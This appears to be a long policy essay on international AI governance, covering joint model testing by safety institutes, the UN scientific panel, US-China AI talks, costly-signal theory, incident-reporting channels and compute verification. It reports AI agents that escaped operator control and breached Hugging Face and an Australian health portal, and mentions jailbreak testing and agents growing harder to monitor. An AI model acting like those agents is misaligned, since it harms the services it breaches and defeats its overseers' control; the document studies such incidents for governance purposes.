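Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 the institutes and equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the same members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

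The network's main achievement is a series of joint tests. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They measured its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made up facts that were not in a document it had been given. They partly wanted to find out why competent teams might get different scores for the same model. Small choices, such as how a tester words a question or runs the model, can change the result.

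A second exercise, led by Singapore, covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. Nine members took part, not including the United States. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test whether two open-weight models would help with crimes, expose private information or infringe copyright, and whether users could trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. An AI system used to grade the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders, and its reliability varied.

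This second finding matters for trust. Suppose a Korean team reports that a model gives dangerous answers twice as often as a British team found. The model may be less safe in Korean, the translation may have changed the question, or the automatic grader may have misread the answers. If the teams used the same procedure and kept the answers, they can look for the cause together. If they published only their scores, either might suspect the other of carelessness or of wanting to make a company look bad.

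In July 2025 the member institutes moved on to testing AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and Britain led tests of agents' hacking abilities. The institutes concentrated on finding sound test methods and did not try to rank the models. An agent can get the right result in an unsafe way, so testers have to check the record of what it did as well as the outcome.

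Joint testing mainly builds trust in competence. Each institute sees how carefully the others work and learns which of their results it could rely on in an emergency. Joint testing is weaker evidence of the institutes' intentions, because the exercises used public models and published test questions, so the institutes revealed few secrets by taking part. The institutes also did not try to agree on how much help a model could give someone making a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues considered such tests riskier to share with a rival.

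The network has so far built this trust among countries that mostly had friendly relations already. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together universities, laboratories and research institutes, some close to the government, rather than being a single state testing laboratory like Britain's. It also represents China in international discussions. The association was not a member of the network when the network changed its name.

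In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative in Geneva that called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. The launch shows that Chinese institutions want to help shape common tests. Giving foreign testers access to an unreleased Chinese model would be much stronger evidence of good faith, but the launch does not show that they would do so.

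Smaller countries are forming groups too. Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN to establish a regional AI safety network. Its minister Gobind Singh Deo told the New Delhi meeting that such work had to outlast the governments that started it, and that standards would be strong only on paper without the ability to enforce them. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo compared AI safety with aviation. Regulators needed measurements of the turbulence an Airbus A380 leaves in different conditions, not just agreement that turbulence was dangerous, to decide how far behind it other aircraft should stay.

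### The UN's scientific panel

Rival governments can also disagree about the facts before they discuss what to do. The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the evidence for all its members. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which has most of the world's leading AI computing power, has therefore opposed the panel from the start.

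The members came from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Their chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Their preliminary report of 1 July 2026 warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The length of the software tasks that AI agents could handle was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The report also said that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

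The panel made no policy recommendations. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, this was to protect the panel's scientific standing. It also cannot set rules or enforce standards (UNRIC, *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*). China could accept the panel's finding that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems without accepting an American proposal for what to do about them, and the United States could accept it without accepting a Chinese proposal.

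The panel's independence is in dispute. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He also criticises the founding resolution for not explaining how the panel would set its rules of procedure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report does not settle how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

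When governments designed the panel, developing countries wanted some influence over its administration and the choice of experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke contrasts the result with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help to choose the questions and approve the summary. That process takes six to seven years and has become increasingly political, but governments find it harder to dismiss the findings after approving a summary. The AI panel wrote its first report in about three months, so it could keep up with the technology, but the United States has no such stake in its findings.

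Governments could also influence the panel. One member, Song Haitao, heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he presented the panel's work on governance in Geneva. It says he also praised China for systematically helping developing countries through the UN, and recommended open-source AI as a route for the global South. Both points match his government's position. He may sincerely believe them, and Xinhua may have chosen the remarks it liked best, but an American official could reasonably ask whether he was speaking for the panel or for China.

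The report gives little sign that technology companies softened it, as they would hardly have chosen to publicise its finding that assurance of safety depends largely on their own goodwill. Public rules on when a member with a conflict of interest must stand aside would be a stronger defence. The panel could set these rules before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

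The UN panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments supported at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed to the review's second edition, published in February 2026. The review concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers subjects such as farming, education and the economy. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers to the review, and Britain staffs it. The panel has a wider membership and answers to a body in which every country has a vote, so countries that distrust a British project may accept its findings more readily.

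Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two reports had helped bring different forums closer together in their views of the risks. The reports' agreement with each other is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much of the same research. The United States also withheld its endorsement from the review's second edition. Washington and Beijing have therefore not both formally accepted either document's account of the facts.

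### The Geneva dialogue

The UN's other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, a week after the panel's report. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of its two chairs, hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). He was referring to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

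The meeting ended with a summary by the chairs, which commits no government to anything. The UN Secretary-General proposed a pledge on child safety and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons. The United States took part at a working level, sending an adviser from the White House science office who emphasised economic growth and the adoption of AI. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

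In *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, Knight proposed judging the meeting by whether it created lasting ways to learn and coordinate, such as networks for sharing information about failures and independent centres for testing models. By that standard it achieved little. A second session is planned for New York in May 2027, but the forum has no mandate beyond that, even though more than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue. The scientific panel has a three-year remit, so it could still be writing reports after the forum it was meant to inform has closed.

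Defenders of this first meeting can fairly reply that it should be judged by who came. Countries with no frontier developer heard the panel's evidence alongside the others and could question countries that have one. One specialist in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought the UN would do best coordinating other institutions. The participants doubted that the General Assembly would produce much of substance in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

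A separate commission, which first met in Geneva the day after the dialogue ended, takes a different approach by bringing together about 40 political leaders, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Its mandate is to widen access and build trust. Stokel-Walker notes that it has no members from civil society or universities. Heads of government and chief executives can act quickly if they agree, but the commission was not set up to regulate the companies represented on it.

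### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. Another eight signed at the end of July, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

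China was the first to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Foreign Ministry spokesman told reporters on 9 November, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted it by decree later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force, so the site may have confused the two. The Chinese spokesman spoke of advancing preparations and getting the organisation running, which suggests that most of its work had yet to begin.

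WAICO's stated purpose is to help countries use AI, especially countries in the global South. Klerk.ru mentions exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies and setting up joint research and teaching. None of the published descriptions mentions inspections or limits on frontier AI. WAICO offers the kind of help that governments asked the UN for, and many of them will care more about that help than about who hosts the organisation.

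WAICO's first 29 signatories included no G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' summary thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had so far helped other countries mainly by releasing open-weight models. They also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led group on chips and minerals, would divide countries into two camps. The division is not complete, since Kazakhstan has joined both.

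WAICO could still help build trust if its members used it to report incidents or test models, including Chinese ones, and shared the results with outsiders. If China let the organisation, which it hosts, examine Chinese developers, that would be better evidence of China's intentions than the number of signatures.

### What each arrangement provides

In the table, a dash marks an empty cell. "Checks" means that someone other than the party can examine whether it is following a rule.

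| Arrangement | Shared facts | Shared tests | Reporting | Binding duties | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | A common definition of AI | – | – | – | – |
| Hiroshima Process | – | – | Voluntary reports by companies | – | – |
| Four summits | Support for a scientific review | – | – | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report | A review of AI's risks | – | – | – | – |
| Council of Europe convention | – | – | Governments' reports, once in force | Human rights duties, once in force | – |
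| Institutes' network | Findings on test methods | Joint exercises | – | – | – |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly assessment | – | – | – | – |
| Global Dialogue | – | – | – | – | – |
| WAICO | – | – | – | Duties of membership, with no reported limits on AI | – |

Multilateral AI arrangements have done most to establish shared facts, which rivals can do without giving anything up. Only the network of AI safety institutes has shared tests, and China does not belong to it. None of the arrangements provides for independent checks on compliance. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, but its parties would be reviewing one another's self-reports. The Global Dialogue gives governments a place to talk but requires nothing of them afterwards. No arrangement imposes a binding duty that would apply to a secret attempt to build AGI, so inspectors would currently have no rule to enforce even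 if they detected one.

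## First steps that let rivals test each other's intentions

No government has accepted a limit on AGI that others could check, so rivals have to judge each other by smaller steps. They learn most from steps that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to take.

### Costly signals

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) calls such steps costly signals. In his theory, a trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation, an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it, and neither can tell which kind the other is. A trustworthy state can show its intentions by making a concession that an untrustworthy one would be unwilling to make. Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without demanding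 anything in return. A Soviet leader who hoped to conquer Western Europe would have needed those forces, so Western governments had good reason to trust Gorbachev more.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a government sees a 0.40 chance that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then takes a step, such as letting foreign experts test an unreleased model, that a trustworthy state would take with probability 0.9 and an exploiter with probability 0.3. (These figures are invented.) The new estimate is

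(0.40 × 0.9) / (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 = 0.67.

A second, independent step with the same probabilities raises the chance that the state is trustworthy to 0.86. Only the ratio between the two types of state's probabilities of taking the step matters. Here a trustworthy state is three times as likely as an untrustworthy one to take it, so each step triples the odds, from 2:3 to 2:1 and then to 6:1.

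| What the rival does | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if an exploiter | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Takes a second, independent step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Makes a free gesture instead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Fails to take the step | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Takes a much riskier step | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Declines the riskier step | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

A gesture that requires no sacrifice doesn't help a rival judge a state's intentions, because trustworthy and untrustworthy states would both make it. A government that plans to race in secret will declare that AI should benefit humanity as readily as one that plans to hold back. But failing to take an easy step greatly damages a rival's trust, since a trustworthy state would usually have taken it.

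If trustworthy states always hold back and exploiters never do, the estimate equals *p* in the threshold formula. The threshold in the earlier trust dilemma was 0.71, so this government would still race after its rival's first step but would hold back after the second.

One very risky step would achieve as much as two modest ones, but half of all trustworthy states would be too afraid to take it, and their rivals would then think worse of them. This is a reason to start with a small step, but not one so small that exploiters would take it too.

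The calculation also assumes that an exploiter that has taken the first step would be just as reluctant to take the second. A patient exploiter might take both as part of one plan to win trust, and then the second step would add no evidence of good intentions. Steps that burden different agencies in different ways are harder to fake together. Even so, no series of small steps can rule out a state behaving well for years and cheating only when AGI is close.

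### Small concessions in turn

The psychologist Charles Osgood had turned a similar idea into a practical plan, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and carries the concession out on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing. It invites the rival to choose a step in return. The concession must be easy to observe and must leave the first side able to defend itself. If the rival responds, the next concession can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the first side resists and later offers a different concession.

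President Kennedy did much of this in 1963. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it and said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline that month, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. In October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

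In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) treated these months as a test of theories like Osgood's. The results are hard to interpret. Both countries had finished long series of atmospheric nuclear tests in late 1962, and Soviet planners already preferred missiles to bombers, so neither side gave up much in the opening moves, which made them weak signals by Kydd's standard. The treaty was a stronger signal, because Kennedy had to persuade two-thirds of the Senate to accept it. But the Cuban missile crisis the previous October had badly frightened both leaders, and they might have sought an agreement anyway. Kennedy's death in November 1963 ended the experiment before anyone could see how far it would go.

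One way Osgood's plan suits AI is that nobody has to negotiate the first move. The US government could announce that for six months it would warn China about any AI agent that escaped from an American developer, and invite China to choose a step in return. If China did nothing, the United States could let the offer lapse, having shared some embarrassing news without giving up any of its lead in AI.

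### The American and Chinese record since 2024

The United States and China have mostly exchanged promises to talk rather than concessions. After Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they authorised government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The paper names only American officials, and a Chinese delegate might well describe the meeting differently.

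In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi promised that a person would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the promise still allows AI to sort radar data or recommend a target.

The Geneva talks did not continue under Trump. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to take them up and that it did not seem interested. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the choice of delegates. White House and State Department officials had led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania had led the Chinese side. None of these offices could test a frontier model or had authority over one, so no agency had begun work that would outlast the change of president. Both explanations could be true, but only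 the second points to a remedy that does not depend on who wins an election.

Interest revived in May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. After the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Asia Society notes that by July the US government had issued no matching statement. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claimed the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, rather than out of concern for safety.

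Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the first written commitments. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House fact sheet that contains the American one, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one. During the visit and in Shenzhen two months later, officials said much more than either government put in writing.

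| Meeting in 2026 | Published by the United States | Published by China | Officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No announcement of AI talks | The governments will hold an AI dialogue | Before the summit, an American official wanted a channel for AI matters |
| Washington, September | An "SI" dialogue, next exchange by November; a channel for "SI" incidents | An "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November; a channel for "AI" incidents | Trump was reluctant to add guardrails |
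| Shenzhen, November | No written version of the military promise | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | Bessent reported a promise on military decisions; Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" |

The September texts match on the dialogue and the channel, which is the firmest result of the three meetings. But the White House said the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Since the two governments gave different accounts of whether they had agreed on a term, outsiders should be cautious about promises that neither has written down.

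The promise on military decisions is the most important of these. Rediff quotes Bessent as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might comply with the second version but not the first. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Global Times (2026), does not mention military decisions.

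The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on are vaguer still. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

A week earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Neither Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention such an exchange, or a session of the dialogue that both governments had scheduled for November. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had agreed in principle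 to explore the incident channel, but its scope and operation were still unclear.

So far, the two governments have little reason to change their estimates of each other. Agreeing to a dialogue requires them to give up almost nothing, and a government that planned to exploit its rival might welcome one as a way to learn about the rival's models. The summits did keep the two sides talking through a tense month. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US government tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The restrictions are also weak evidence about how the United States would behave under an AGI agreement. A government that wanted to contain China would impose them, but so would one that hoped for a safety agreement and wanted to keep its military lead until it had one.

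Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December, and *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation among the topics. Signs from China ahead of the meeting are mixed. A Global Times opinion piece published on 2 December, *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, proposed model safety testing and joint work against cybercrime to increase mutual trust. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that nobody should restrict AI development merely because of fears about it, according to the Russian agency TASS. He made an exception for systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. That exception covers much of what people mean by loss of control, so negotiators could begin there.

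### How an incident channel could work

Both governments have promised an incident channel, but as Berkowitz observed in September, they have not made clear which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. A working channel needs both of these details and several other parts.

A channel for rivals to share incident reports has to begin with a duty on companies to report incidents to their own government. Existing duties are uneven. A Californian law gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but it did not design this rule for runaway agents. For a channel to work, each country would need one national rule that requires both developers and victims of an intrusion to report. A reasonable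 deadline would be 24 hours after a company has good grounds to suspect that an AI system has acted outside its operator's control.

The governments then have to agree on a threshold for sending a warning, and specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo would have governments send a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the warning might come after the damage. One rule could combine the two, requiring a written notice for unauthorised access and an immediate call once an essential service is at risk. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly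 about an incident affecting nuclear command.

Sisson also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. No government would use the channel to confess to an attack it had ordered. A government could use it to deny an attack, but an attacker would issue the same denial. The channel is therefore mainly useful for accidents and for crimes that neither government wants.

Choosing a contact point is hard because both countries have what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand frontier models have little power and those with power cannot evaluate the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most testing expertise in the US government but cannot order a company to do anything. In China, several ministries claim responsibility for AI, but no body is clearly empowered to assess frontier risks. Each side could pair a technical desk,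 staffed around the clock, with a named senior official who could order a company to disconnect a system and reach the president at any hour. The desk and the official should stay in place under a new administration, since the Geneva talks lacked that continuity.

A first notice should go out within 24 hours of the company's report, even if much is still unknown. It would need to include:

- when the incident began and whether it is continuing
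- which systems it has reached, with technical details that help defenders recognise it
- who operated the AI system, if known
- what the sender has done to contain it, and what the receiver should do

The sender would update the notice every week until it had identified and contained the source. The sender would have to give a full account within 30 days of the notice that identified the source.

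Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A notice need not include model weights, training methods or the instructions that the company had given the agent. The most sensitive detail is any unrepaired software flaw that the agent used, because the receiver could use it to spy. The sender could first explain how to block the intrusion, and describe the flaw only after its own companies had repaired it. The governments should also agree that a notice is not an admission of liability, and that the receiver may use its contents only for defence. Neither government can enforce the limit on use, so each should assume that the other's intelligence services will read everything.

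Regular drills, like the hourly tests of the 1963 hotline, would show whether these arrangements worked. An AI channel is more likely to fail in a company's legal department than on the line itself, so a drill should start inside the company. Twice a year, each government could give one of its own developers a harmless mock incident without warning, and the other government could record how long the notice took to arrive. A government that kept missing the deadline would at least learn before a real incident that it could not keep its promise.

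### The Hugging Face incident by its dates

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what these rules would have changed. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and outside reviewers published their reports on 26 August.

| Date | Event | What the channel would have required |
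|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack | Nothing, because OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | If Hugging Face suspected AI agents, a report to the government by 17 July and a first notice to China by 18 July, source unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to its agents | A report by 21 July and a notice naming the source by 22 July |
| 21 August | – | The full account, five days before the public reports |

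China would have learned who was responsible eleven days after the attack began. OpenAI itself didn't know for the first nine days, and the two reporting deadlines account for the other two. Cutting each deadline to an hour would have saved less than two days. Requiring developers to monitor their own agents, so that they notice within hours when one has left its permitted area, could have saved more than a week.

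The incident might not have crossed Chan's threshold, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were both American companies. It would have crossed Triolo's, which counts unauthorised access in either country. China had a practical reason to want a warning, because many Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face. An agent loose on the internet is also unlikely to stay within one country. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent later breached one of its health data portals. Other countries need either their own channels or a right to receive copies of the warnings.

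A notice on 18 July would have been a weak signal, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A notice on 22 July blaming a leading American company would have been a strong signal if it had reached China before the news did, because an exploiter would have been tempted to wait and see whether anybody found out.

A reporting duty also makes silence easier to interpret. Suppose that without one, a trustworthy government would send notice of only 30% of incidents, because it would not hear about the rest in time, and an exploiter would send notice of 10%. If China then discovered an incident that the United States had not reported, its estimate that the United States is trustworthy would fall only from 0.40 to 0.34, because the United States might not have known about it. With a reporting duty and the earlier notice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the estimate would fall to 0.09.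 Accepting a reporting duty is therefore itself a signal, because the government gives up the excuse that it didn't know.

### What developers have offered one another

Developers can also build trust with each other without waiting for governments. American competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree to slow down, so they have mostly made separate public pledges and invited others to match them. This resembles Osgood's method.

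In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to slow down and proposed that developers embed outside evaluators in their companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and internal decisions that a company would never publish, so a developer with something to hide would be reluctant to let one in. But even a careless developer might accept an evaluator if it could choose what the evaluator sees and remove what it dislikes from the report, as Anthropic removed evidence from METR's. The pledge would be a much stronger signal if evaluators could warn a government or the other developers without the company's permission.

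The White House accord of 29 September was a weaker step. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Refusing to sign in front of the president might have hurt a company more than signing, so a rival could infer almost nothing from the signatures. Outsiders can learn more by checking whether the companies follow through. If one company has an independent auditor a year from now and another does not, that difference will be evidence about their intentions.

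In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common standards based on two principles. First, superintelligence should exceed human intelligence only within limits, which could rise as people get better at controlling AI. Second, developers should not pass each successive capability threshold until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It has not set any of the limits, and it leaves society to decide how far AI should surpass people.

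To measure capability, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

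Perplexity is attractive as a shared measure because it takes little compute to calculate and does not require anyone to agree on what intelligence is. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. A model that had seen the text in training would also score too well. Outsiders could solve some of these problems by testing every model on the same unpublished text. A threshold based on perplexity alone would still be easy to evade, because a developer could make a model far more capable by giving it better tools or more time to think, without changing its perplexity on a fixed passage.

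OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, "despite its competitive sensitivity", and presents this as a concrete step. Publishing them does put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since competitors can use them to judge how fast it is moving. But a company that was ahead might like to show its lead whether or not it intended to be careful, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figures. They also measure OpenAI's strength, not its precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how close a rival was could tempt teams to cut precautions. Competitors would learn more about whether OpenAI was keeping to its own second principle from evidence on monitorability.

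OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence. By its own account, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost". A company that cared only about winning would have been less likely to do this. But it might still have done so after a series of embarrassing incidents, to avoid lawsuits or regulation, so the pause is only moderate evidence. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its competitors have a similar problem, since they have only OpenAI's word for what it stopped.

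### Do small steps take the place of real limits?

Critics can object that channels, evaluators and voluntary accords let leaders claim progress while the race continues. The treaty that followed Kennedy's speech supports this objection. It moved nuclear tests underground, which ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public and so removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still has not entered into force.

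AI could follow the same path. If an incident channel prevented the most frightening accidents, voters might stop asking for limits on the systems that cause them. Trump's statements in Shenzhen fit this worry, since he welcomed minimum guardrails the same day he ruled out strong regulation. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, so he may see the channel as the end of the process.

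The objection is strongest if a binding limit is within reach and the small steps use up the political will for it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that a binding limit is within reach. He said the results of the September summit might be close to the most that the current relationship allows. If he is right, refusing small steps would leave the two governments with nothing. But his judgement could quickly become outdated. Mythos changed the Trump administration's attitude to talks within weeks.

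Steps also differ in how much institutional capacity they create. An unwritten promise about military decisions creates no staff, records or duties, so it can easily stand in for a real limit. A channel built on a reporting duty gives each government technical staff, a legal right to information from its developers, and a record of notices that the other side can check against its own findings. Any future cap on training would need the staff and the legal right, and the record would help each side decide whether to sign. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step in to settle every dispute.

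Governments can make it harder to use the channel as a substitute for further steps by tying each step to the next. The agreement setting up the channel could fix a date for the first drill, require both sides to publish how long their notices took, and commit them to discuss a specific limit after the channel passes two drills. A government that wanted the channel only as a substitute would probably resist that last clause, which would give the other side some evidence of its intentions.

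## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

An incident channel deals with accidents that both governments would want to disclose, but a limit on AGI would also need verification that can detect what a government wants to hide. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to independently confirm, for example, how developers trained a system, what it can do, and whether they tested its safety properly. Each needs different evidence, so what inspectors check depends on what the agreement forbids.

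### What each rule requires inspectors to find out

The parties might cap how much computing anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, explains that such a cap can limit either the total number of operations or the processing speed, and that the agreement must specify which types of chip to track. To show compliance, a party would have to list its AI chips, account for what they did, and show that it had no others.

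The accounting has to be precise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the United States for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty could use the same figure as a cap. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in a common training format. A country with 500,000 of them could do up to 4.9 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a forbidden run could use as little as about 2% of its capacity. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for about 98% of that capacity.

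If the rule requires a safety test before release, inspectors need to know that the developer released the same model it tested, that the test ran as agreed, and that the result met the agreed standard. They can check that the models match by comparing their digital fingerprints. They would also need to know what the developer's chips are doing, to make sure the developer is not already using an untested model on a large scale inside the company.

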